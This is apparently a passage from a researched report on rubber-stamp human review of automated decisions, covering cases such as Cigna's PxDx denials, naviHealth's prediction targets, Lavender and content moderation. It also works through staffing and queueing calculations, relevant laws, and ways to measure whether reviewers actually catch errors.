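Participants reviewed only ten tables, had no deadline, and could type a corrected number in seconds. The effect could be larger for a reviewer with a quota who must write a justification, phone a colleague or redo the work. Beck and colleagues note that the requirement to correct errors might feel more burdensome over a longer task, but their experiment was too short to test this. They recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct those it flags, which would make agreeing and disagreeing equally quick for the first group. The organisation would still have to pay for the second group's time.

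Participants would not have caught every error by trying harder. They caught 82% of misspelled or made-up values and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they could not recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. People who lack the knowledge to recognise an error will often miss it even when they lose nothing by disagreeing.

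### Cutting staff before measuring the review work

An organisation that buys an automated system often expects to need fewer people. If it cuts jobs before it knows how long review takes, reviewers' workload will be based on the estimate in the business case.

Suppose ten people process 1,000 items a day by hand, at 4.2 minutes each. The organisation automates the work, assumes that checking an output takes one minute, and keeps three people, who have 1,260 working minutes a day between them. But 150 of the outputs turn out to need the full 4.2 minutes of work after the first check. The first checks take 1,000 minutes, leaving 260 for work that needs 630, so the reviewers can do only about 62 of the 150 difficult items properly. A fourth person would have given them enough time for all 150. The numbers are invented, but in any department where people must check every output once, the shortage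 falls on the difficult items.

Cutting costs at an earlier stage of the work can have a similar effect. Day says that Cigna moved much of its nursing work to the Philippines and that the files she received increasingly contained errors. If so, each file needed more checking, but she still scored better for finishing it quickly.

Staff cuts do not necessarily do harm. The laboratory that adopted the Genius screening system needed fewer technologists for the same volume and still reported more abnormal findings, though some of these may be false alarms. An organisation can keep its old staffing for the first few months after adopting an automated system, measure how long review takes, and then decide how many posts it can cut.

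### Hurried review and nominal review

In hurried review, people try to examine each item but run out of time. Nominal review involves no real examination, often because nobody designed the process to include one. Both can produce identical records, with the same number of approvals per hour, but they need different remedies. More time helps a hurried reviewer but does little for someone whose screen shows only a list of case numbers and a button.

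To tell hurried review from nominal review, an investigator can ask what a reviewer would do with twice the time. A hurried reviewer can name the steps they have been skipping, but a nominal reviewer may have none to name, because they cannot open the evidence or have no criteria to apply to it. The investigator can also check the staffing plan. If the organisation never budgeted enough hours for anyone to read the files, it cannot have expected anyone to read them, whatever its written procedure requires.

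Hurried reviewers can also end up reviewing in name only. According to Day, Cigna expected its doctors to read the nurses' files and gave them access to the records, yet some of them stopped reading and pasted in the denial. These doctors could still have done a real review, and a lower target might have led them to do so.

### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna used a different process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), for cheaper treatment. It compares the codes on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test or procedure necessary. Cigna automatically pays claims whose codes match and sends the rest to a medical director, who can sign the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

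Such an average is normally the total time divided by the number of claims. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours for all the doctors together. A doctor who takes a minute to sign a batch of 50 has the same average as one who studies one claim for a minute and signs the other 49 unseen, so the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. But it does mean that no more than 2% of the claims can have received a full minute. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, so practice may have varied or the average may have included other work.

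ProPublica later attributed the figure to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but it did not explain the calculation. If the spreadsheets used a standard time, like the handle times on Day's dashboard, the figure would be Cigna's planning assumption rather than a measurement. The lawsuit's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the same 1.2 seconds, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

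The volume of denials is informative even without the average. The table assumes that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per denial | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 63 |

If doctors had spent four minutes on each denial, the time Cigna's dashboard listed for a prior authorization, the work would have occupied most of the doctors who received that dashboard. According to the internal records, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if that doctor had done nothing else, each claim could have received only about 9.5 seconds. ProPublica cites court testimony from a case involving the insurer Aetna that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, which is nearly 11 minutes per case over 1,800 working hours.

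Cost also made individual examination unlikely. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna would save that money only if nobody examined the claims in the ordinary way. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team designed the process, said that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed the PxDx claims and that having doctors review them would have meant hiring many more.

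If these accounts are right, PxDx was nominal review, because the process did not require doctors to examine the cases they signed. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared these cases, but they would not have seen the patients' records even if they had signed more slowly.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna Healthcare describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The review takes place after treatment, so it affects who pays, not whether the patient receives care. Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically, and doctors can appeal the rest or resubmit them with a different diagnosis code. The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months, which would be the other 6% if PxDx processed about five million claims in that time.

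In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It doesn't give a different figure there or in its public statement.

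Much of the dispute is about whether diagnosis codes are enough to decide medical necessity. If the rule is that Cigna pays for a vitamin D test only when the claim lists one of about 200 codes, a doctor can confirm a mismatch quickly, and reading the patient's records would not change the result. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna promised a doctor's judgement about the individual patient, which nobody can make from a code.

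In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to pay for a patient's vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor considered the appeal and upheld the denial because the records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The case doesn't fit hurried or nominal review very well, because the second doctor had examined it and, in the outside reviewer's view, still reached the wrong answer. More time would not have helped without a better rule.

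On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed the lawsuit's claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. The insurance plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports.

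The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) did not establish how long anyone spent on a claim. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The order did settle whether PxDx had processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna gave sworn evidence that it had not, and those plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so the judge dismissed their legal claims about the process. Patients can evidently be mistaken about whether a particular system was used to deny their claims.

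Answering the remaining questions will take at least another year. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) set deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone in the same position, 11 January 2027 for Cigna's opposition and 15 March 2027 for the plaintiffs' reply, subject to the judge's approval. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents and testimony may show how Cigna calculated its doctors' speed, but the case could end without a finding on this.

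### naviHealth's target for agreeing with a prediction

An organisation can also discourage disagreement directly, by setting a target for how closely staff follow the system. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news outlet, that managers had told staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and had narrowed this to 1% in 2023. Staff who departed from the predictions risked discipline.

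For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a single extra day would miss it. If it applied to the average of all a manager's patients, extra days for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. Either way, a case manager could spend an hour reading each file, conclude that the prediction was wrong and still have a reason to follow it. The review may be thorough, rather than hurried or nominal, but the target penalises one of its possible results.

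UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide coverage. It said the tool served as a guide to the care a patient might need, and that decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in Minnesota on 14 November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The parties were still disputing access to documents in early 2026. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the case alongside the one against Cigna. No court has decided whether the reported targets caused anyone to lose care they were entitled to.

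### What successful appeals reveal about errors

The naviHealth plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, and they present this as the system's error rate. The chair of a congressional committee argued more carefully about Cigna. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization refusals, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The chair wrote that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying bills their insurance should have covered.

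People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the denials they contest are not a fair sample of all denials. With the committee's figures, patients would appeal 200 of 1,000 denials and win 160, and nobody would recheck the other 800. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the share of wrongful denials could be from 16% to 96%. For PxDx the range would be wider still, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

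A successful appeal may also depend on information the first reviewer lacked. Cigna says that its medical directors would overturn a denial if the patient or doctor supplied evidence that the service was necessary. Such a reversal shows that the first decision was wrong for the patient, but not that a slower reading of the same claim would have prevented the error. To estimate how many errors haste causes, researchers would need independent doctors to decide a random sample of denials, appealed or not, twice, first from the codes alone and then from the full records.

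### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation that human review was only a formality concerns the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. One officer said they handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

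Sixty such checks take 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled the shift, lack of time cannot explain why the checks were so short. The officers did describe pressure to produce more targets, but on this account the check itself covered very little. Confirming a target's sex could reveal an error when the system had marked a woman, but not when it had marked the wrong man, however long the officer looked.

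The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Those rules don't establish that analysts did so. The testimony is also limited, because it comes from six anonymous officers and can't establish how the whole military worked. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be the base rate of errors. Nobody has published how many of those errors the reviewers caught, so the detection rate is unknown even if the testimony is entirely accurate.

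### Speed and accuracy scores for content moderators

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break the platform's rules, often after software or a user has flagged them. Paul Barrett of New York University estimated in 2020 that about 15,000 moderators reviewed some three million items a day for Facebook. That is 200 items per moderator, or one every 144 seconds over an eight-hour shift with no breaks.

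Ellen Silver, then a Facebook executive, wrote in 2018 that the company did not require moderators to review a set number of posts and encouraged them to take the time they needed. She said it gave them guidelines for how long different kinds of content might take so that it could plan staffing. Cigna defended its handle times in much the same way. At both companies, a planning estimate made at headquarters could have become a quota by the time it reached reviewers, especially at Facebook, where outside contractors employed most of the moderators.

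Unlike the doctors at Cigna, Facebook's moderators also had a target for quality. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that one contractor, Cognizant, had to reach 95% accuracy at its Phoenix office. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions and counted how often they agreed. The target gives moderators a reason not to rush, but the score is much less precise than a count of finished items. If an auditor rechecks 50 decisions, a moderator who is right 95% of the time will miss the target in 46% of samples by chance. Moderators may also learn to guess what the auditor will decide, which raises the score without improving their judgement.

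The audits produced an error rate. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that its reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that this would mean at least 300,000 mistakes a day. But the figure does not separate hurried decisions from hard ones or from disagreements about unclear rules, or posts flagged by software from posts reported by users. To find out how many of the mistakes came from the pace, Facebook would have had to give some moderators fewer posts and compare their audit results with everyone else's.

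## Setting workload limits and staffing levels

Facebook and Cigna both said they used handling times to plan staffing. An organisation can do that without turning the times into targets if it first decides whether review is worth having, then measures how long a careful review takes, works out how many people that requires and adds some spare capacity. If it starts from the number of reviewers it already employs, it fixes the time per item before checking whether that time is enough.

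### Whether to use a reviewer at all

A rough test of whether review is worth its cost is how many hours of work each caught error takes:

**hours per caught error = hours per item ÷ (base rate × detection rate)**

Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and catches 70% of wrong outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, reviewers spend about 4.8 hours for each error they catch. If only 0.1% are wrong, they spend about 95 hours, and probably more, because people catch a smaller share of rare errors. It may be worth spending 95 hours to find a missed cancer but not a misfiled invoice.

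Automated checks suit errors that a rule can describe, such as a bill for treatment dated before the patient was born. They cover every item without fatigue, but they find only the errors that someone has written a rule for. Reviewing a sample suits errors that are easy to reverse. Checking 300 of 6,000 items at four minutes each takes 20 hours, or about a day's work for three people. At best, this stops one error in twenty before it takes effect, but it can show that a system has started to go wrong.

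Sometimes the work is better done by hand. Suppose an item takes five minutes by hand, checking the system's output takes four, and 30% of outputs then need redoing from scratch. Each item now takes 5.5 minutes on average, so automation has added work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives similar advice in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design, and that organisations should not use it until they have dealt with the risks.

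There is also a case for letting the system act without human approval. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself improve decisions, and that combining people and machines can produce the weaknesses of both. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What is ADM?* (2026) that full automation makes decisions quicker and more consistent, and bases them on criteria that the organisation can audit and improve. When people refuse as few dangerous commands as they did in Anthropic's experiment, their approval adds delay and false reassurance but little safety.

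In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight proposes that health insurers automate clear claims using known rules and have people decide the exceptions, with the evidence in front of them. CureIS Healthcare, which produced the article, has a commercial interest in the idea, but the division of labour is sensible if the system can tell which claims are clear.

According to the ICO, an error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people under full automation, and there may be nobody to notice that the same strange result keeps appearing. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

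If reviewers have always had to hurry, their poor results are weak grounds for replacing them. People who catch 20% of errors with one minute per output might catch 70% with four. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends evaluating whether an agency has arranged a task so that scrutiny is realistic under time pressure. An organisation should do this evaluation before concluding that human review doesn't work.

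### Timing a careful review

Old records are a poor guide to how long a review should take. If reviewers have been hurrying, their average time leaves out the steps they skip. A better method is to time several ordinary reviewers, with no target and no other duties, on a random sample of real outputs. They should carry out every step in the written procedure, including correcting whatever they reject, while someone records handling time and examination time separately.

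The reviewers may work more slowly than usual because someone is timing them. The organisation can check for this by repeating the timing exercise at two or three set speeds, with known errors among the items. If reviewers catch as many errors at four minutes per item as they do at six, then four minutes per item is enough.

The plan should use the mean review time rather than the median, because the hard items take up working time too. If 80% of items take 2.5 minutes and 20% take ten, the mean is four minutes but the median is 2.5. For 6,000 items a day, a manager who used the median would hire 39 people when the work needs 62, leaving no time for most of the work on the hard items.

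The measurement also goes out of date when a system update changes how long an output takes to check. The EDPS advises organisations to re-examine their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

### From minutes to reviewers

The number of reviewers follows from the time per review, here including handling:

**reviewers needed = items × minutes per item ÷ usable minutes per reviewer**

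Reviewing 6,000 items a day at four minutes each takes 400 hours. If each reviewer has 6.5 usable hours after breaks and meetings, 62 reviewers must be present each day. If 12% of staff are away on an average day because of holidays, illness or training, the organisation has to employ 71.

If the organisation has only 20 reviewers, they have 130 hours between them, or 78 seconds per item. If handling takes 24 of those seconds, reviewers would have 54 seconds to examine each item, a quarter of the 216 seconds a careful review needs.

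Twenty people can review 1,950 items a day at the careful pace. If more arrive, the organisation can choose which 1,950 they review, hire more people, process fewer items or let some items wait. If it does none of these, the reviewers will have to decide for themselves what to skip.

### Spare capacity

Sixty-two reviewers would be busy more than 99% of the time on an average day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why so little slack causes trouble. In the simplest queue, items arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and one reviewer handles them in order. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The load is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the reviewer can finish items.

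If the load is below 100%, the queue settles into a pattern in which it grows from two items to three as often as it shrinks from three to two, and so on for every length. It follows that the chance of finding three items is the chance of finding two multiplied by the load. Adding up all the possible lengths, weighted by their chances, gives:

**average number of items in the system = load ÷ (1 − load)**

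The count includes the item under review. Dividing it by the arrival rate gives the average time from an item's arrival to the decision.

| Load | Average items in the system | Average time to a decision, at 4 minutes per review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Going from 80% to 95%, the reviewer gets through about 19% more work, but each item takes four times as long to come out.

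A large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a single reviewer at the same load, because when one reviewer gets stuck on a hard case, another is usually free. Sixty-two reviewers could therefore run at a higher load. Their main problem is that volume changes from day to day. At the careful pace, they can review 6,045 items a day. If 6,300 arrive on Monday, 255 are left over. An ordinary day has room for only 45 extra items, so the team needs nearly six more days to catch up.

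| Planned load | Reviewers present | Most items they can review carefully in a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 62 | 6,045 |
| 90% | 69 | 6,727 |
| 85% | 73 | 7,117 |
| 80% | 77 | 7,507 |

With 73 reviewers, each person has about an hour a day with no items to review, which the organisation can use for training or for rechecking difficult items. The right load depends on how much a department's volume varies. A department with steady volume can plan for a 90% load, but one that regularly gets 7,000 items on a Monday needs at least 72 reviewers that day, whatever its weekly average.

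### What people do when the queue grows

The queueing formula assumes that people work at the same speed however many items are waiting. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) tested that assumption in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, using records from a large American teaching hospital. None of the staff were reviewing automated outputs. Across more than 17,000 trips by porters moving patients, a 20% increase in load shortened the average 13-minute trip by half a minute. Among about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients, a 10% increase in load shortened the hospital stay by about two days.

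The faster pace did not last. When the surgical unit's load remained 1% above average for a week, patients stayed almost six hours longer. A 10% increase in this sustained overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death. Busy units also discharged patients early, which was linked to a small increase in deaths. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for patients' risks, but these are still associations in one hospital's records.

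*Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018), a research review, concluded that load can shorten or lengthen service times, depending on the mechanism. At New York toll booths, payments took less time in heavy traffic, partly because drivers who had waited longer were more likely to have their change ready. Call-centre agents slowed down after long stretches without a gap between calls. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* (Berry Jaeker and Tucker, 2017) found both effects in two years of records from 203 California hospitals. As the hospitals filled, patients stayed longer, until staff began discharging them early. Beyond 93% occupancy, stays lengthened again.

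Delasay and colleagues break the time a job takes into parts:

**service time = amount of work ÷ speed + delays along the way**

Two reviewers can cut their time per item by the same amount, one by doing the same checks faster and the other by skipping some. Skipping checks is the greater worry, and the hurried cervical technologists did this when they stopped looking outside the selected fields.

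A short queue doesn't prove that a department has enough staff. If 6,600 items arrive and 62 reviewers clear them all, they have averaged three minutes and 40 seconds per item instead of four minutes. The backlog is zero, so a manager who watches only that figure will miss the change. Managers also have to see the average time per item, and when it falls on busy days, they should ask which checks reviewers dropped.

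### What each protective measure costs

The table shows several protective measures applied to the same 6,000 items. Each row changes one thing from the starting point of four minutes per item, 6.5 usable hours and no spare capacity.

| Measure | Assumption | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---:|
| Workload cap | 97 items a day each | 62 |
| Longer breaks | Half an hour more a day | 67 |
| Judging before seeing the output | 4% to 34% more time per item | 64 to 83 |
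| Second reader for some items | The riskiest 10% | 68 |
| Second reader for every item | Four minutes for each reader | 124 |
| Routing by risk | Eight minutes each for the riskiest 30%, none for the rest | 37 |

A workload cap is the most direct protection against throughput pressure. The cervical studies don't establish the right cap for other jobs, and the EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift without suggesting a figure, so each organisation has to derive one from its own timings. A cap fails on days with many hard items unless those items count for more. It also works only if the organisation has decided what happens to items over the cap.

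The best evidence on breaks comes from tasks in which people watch for rare signals, such as Mackworth's long watches and airport screening at busy times. The EDPS also suggests moving operators between tasks so that review does not become a habit, and requiring "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. An organisation that lengthens breaks should also lower the cap on the number of items, or reviewers will have less time for each one.

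Routing by risk is the only measure in the table that reduces the number of staff needed, and its value depends on how well the organisation can predict which outputs contain errors. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 outputs are wrong, and 20 hurried reviewers check all 6,000 and catch 30% of the errors, or 36. If the same 20 people review only 1,950 outputs, they can work carefully and catch 70% of the errors in them. They catch 63 errors if the routing sends them 90 of the 120, but only 27 if it does no better than chance and sends them 39. In this example, routing catches more errors than hurried review only if the 1,950 outputs contain at least 43% of the errors. These detection rates are invented, but an organisation can do the same calculation with its own.

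Using a system's own confidence to decide which items go to reviewers is risky. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to people, since systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle. If a system has high confidence in wrong outputs, its worst mistakes will bypass the reviewers. Reviewing a small random sample of the items that were not sent to reviewers can show how often this happens.

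Staff may also make their own routing decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose recruitment software rated job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The applicants whom a wrong score would exclude therefore got almost no review. Routing should account for how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

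The evidence for asking reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the output is mixed. In the alien experiment, doing so reduced the effect of hurry on how often people followed poor advice, but in the face-matching experiment people still switched to the system's wrong answers. The range in the table comes from the alien experiment. The lower figure is for people who worked without a clock, and the higher figure is for people who worked with one. The method makes most sense for a small number of decisions where a wrong approval would do serious harm.

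A second reader tends to catch fewer of the remaining errors than the first reader's detection rate would suggest, because colleagues tend to miss the same difficult ones. If two people each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. But rechecking of cervical slides finds only about 30% of what the first technologist missed, and at that rate a second reader would raise detection from 70% to 79%. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS wants the two people to work independently, with a set procedure for settling disagreements. If the organisation adds a second reader without adding staff, it halves the time each reader has for an item, which could make them miss more errors than the second reading catches.

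The last measure is a rule that stops the system from producing more outputs when the queue is full. There is little evidence on how well such rules work, but the threshold is easy to calculate. Sixty-two reviewers finish 930 items an hour at the careful pace, so if nobody should wait more than two hours, the system should stop when the queue reaches 1,860 items. With 20 reviewers, the limit would be 600. The rule should operate automatically so that reviewers don't have to ask for it. The EDPS recommends a related power, "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system over a suspected fault without risk of reprisal. Neither measure helps if items awaiting review take effect by default when a timer runs out.

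### Who waits

When there are too few reviewers, careful review makes people wait longer for decisions. If 6,000 requests for treatment arrive each day and 20 doctors review 1,950 of them, the backlog grows by 4,050 a day. After three days, a new request would wait more than six working days for review. The delay would harm some patients, and others would give up. For an urgent request, a quick decision with a moderate risk of error may be better than a careful one next week.

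California's 2024 law on insurers' use of AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), gives an insurer five business days to decide an ordinary request once it has the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. Regulators can fine insurers that miss these deadlines, so an understaffed insurer has a legal reason to hurry, and the law sets no minimum time for a review.

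Under the same law, only a licensed clinician may refuse or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity, but other staff may approve one. An insurer could therefore reduce the delay by approving most requests immediately and keeping its doctors for possible refusals. If 80% of the 6,000 requests are straightforward approvals, reviewing the other 1,200 at four minutes each takes 80 hours, which requires 13 doctors. If those 1,200 include most of the hard cases and take eight minutes each, the insurer needs 25. Hardly anyone would then check for wrong approvals, so the arrangement suits decisions in which a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval.

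### Legal limits and bans on quotas

Some laws set a maximum number of items, and the clearest example is the limit on cervical slides. New York's statute, in the New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024), shows what is needed to enforce such a limit. Unlike California's early limit, New York's covers everything a technologist examines in a working day, across all employers, and the technologist must tell each laboratory about work already done elsewhere that day. A laboratory may not "require, authorize, encourage or permit" anyone to exceed the limit, so it cannot use the fact that a technologist volunteered as a defense.

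Laboratories must also record each technologist's hours and slides every day and show the records to inspectors on request. A numerical limit is easier to enforce because an inspector can check 95 slides against a limit of 80 without judging how carefully anyone looked. But a legal maximum tends to become the normal setting, as it apparently did when supervisors set each technologist's limit.

Other laws ban quotas. In 2021 California passed *Senate Bill No. 362*, which bans them at chain pharmacies. According to the law firm ECJ, these are chains with at least 75 stores in the state. Quarles' *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California* reports that the reasons given in the bill included overwhelming workloads and the difficulty of deciding whom to discipline when working conditions "leave little choice but noncompliance".

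The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* bars companies from setting quotas for pharmacists and technicians or telling staff about them. It defines a quota as a fixed number or formula against which the company measures how often a pharmacist or technician performs a task. The definition covers prescriptions filled, services given to patients and revenue. The company may still measure a whole store's revenue and assess a pharmacist's competence and quality of care by other means. The definition is broad enough that a chain would probably break the law by judging pharmacists by a formula like the one behind Cigna's scores.

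Banning quotas does not reduce the number of prescriptions a pharmacist has to check. A pharmacist with 400 to check in an eight-hour shift still has 72 seconds for each. California already had a separate rule that a pharmacy must make another employee available to help the pharmacist whenever it is open, which addresses staffing a little more directly. There is little evidence on whether the quota ban has reduced errors. The ban protects pharmacists, whose work includes checking other people's prescriptions, but not reviewers of automated outputs in general.

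### Laws that require real review

Most newer laws require a person to exercise judgement but set no numerical requirements. The EU's AI Act is the broadest. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It specifies a number of reviewers only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

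The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the "necessary support". A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but the text does not mention time or volume, and it leaves the organisation free to organise its own resources. An employer could therefore comply with the explicit wording and still give each reviewer 400 items a day.

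Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much responsibility for automation bias on the makers of systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. Throughput targets are part of that context. The maker can warn overseers about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many outputs they have to check in a given time.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The employer's duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

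The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier House version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the enacted text does not mention AI, so it also covers a doctor who signs whatever a nurse recommends. Signing 50 denials at once would seem to break the rule, but a director who opened each file for ten seconds might technically comply.

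California's SB 1120 prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable and the individual circumstances. An investigator could use the records to check compliance, because a clinician who never opened the patient's history cannot have considered it. The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal.

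Under data protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person reviewed it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes EU guidelines from 2018 under which an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". A person's involvement does not count if they routinely apply the system's result without influencing it. UK statute now similarly defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

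According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance on the new wording, for every decision the reviewer must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, understand the system's limits and take the relevant information into account. Reviewing a sample can therefore be good quality control, but it does not make the unreviewed decisions human ones. An employer who cannot afford to review every case may automate the decisions openly and provide the legal safeguards for the people affected, which is more honest than nominal review and costs less.

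EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that these rules leave a loophole, because a person could press a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. In principle, the ICO's definition already counts such decisions as automated, but applying it requires someone to find out whether the person did more than press the button.

The ICO's inquiry into recruitment is the best available evidence on whether such rules work, and it is discouraging. UK employers had long had guidance that human involvement must be more than a rubber stamp. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with were in practice making solely automated decisions, although they believed they met this standard because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were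 many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

These employers may not be typical, and the ICO did not measure how many suitable people they rejected. But their mistaken belief is a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. In one survey the ICO cites, 84% of UK organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly.

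## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Organisations that want better evidence than employers had in the ICO's inquiry usually start with their override rates and time logs, because they already have them. Neither measures the detection rate. To measure it, an organisation has to recheck finished items or plant items with known errors among the real ones.

### What an override rate can prove

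The override rate mixes the errors that reviewers catch with the right outputs that they spoil:

**override rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × share of right outputs overridden**

Suppose 3% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of these but also change 1% of the right outputs. In 1,000 outputs they change 24 wrong ones and about 10 right ones, so they approve 96.6%. These reviewers catch most errors, but a manager might take their approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. Reviewers who caught nothing could have the same approval rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs.

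When reviewers' override rate is lower than the base rate of errors, they must be missing some errors. If 3% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 1%, they have caught at most a third of the errors, even if every override was correct. To make this comparison, the organisation needs its own estimate of the base rate. It can get one by asking experts to work through a random sample slowly, without seeing the system's answers.

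Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 3.4% to 2%, the system may be wrong on 1.3% of outputs instead of 3%, or reviewers may be catching a third of errors instead of 80%.

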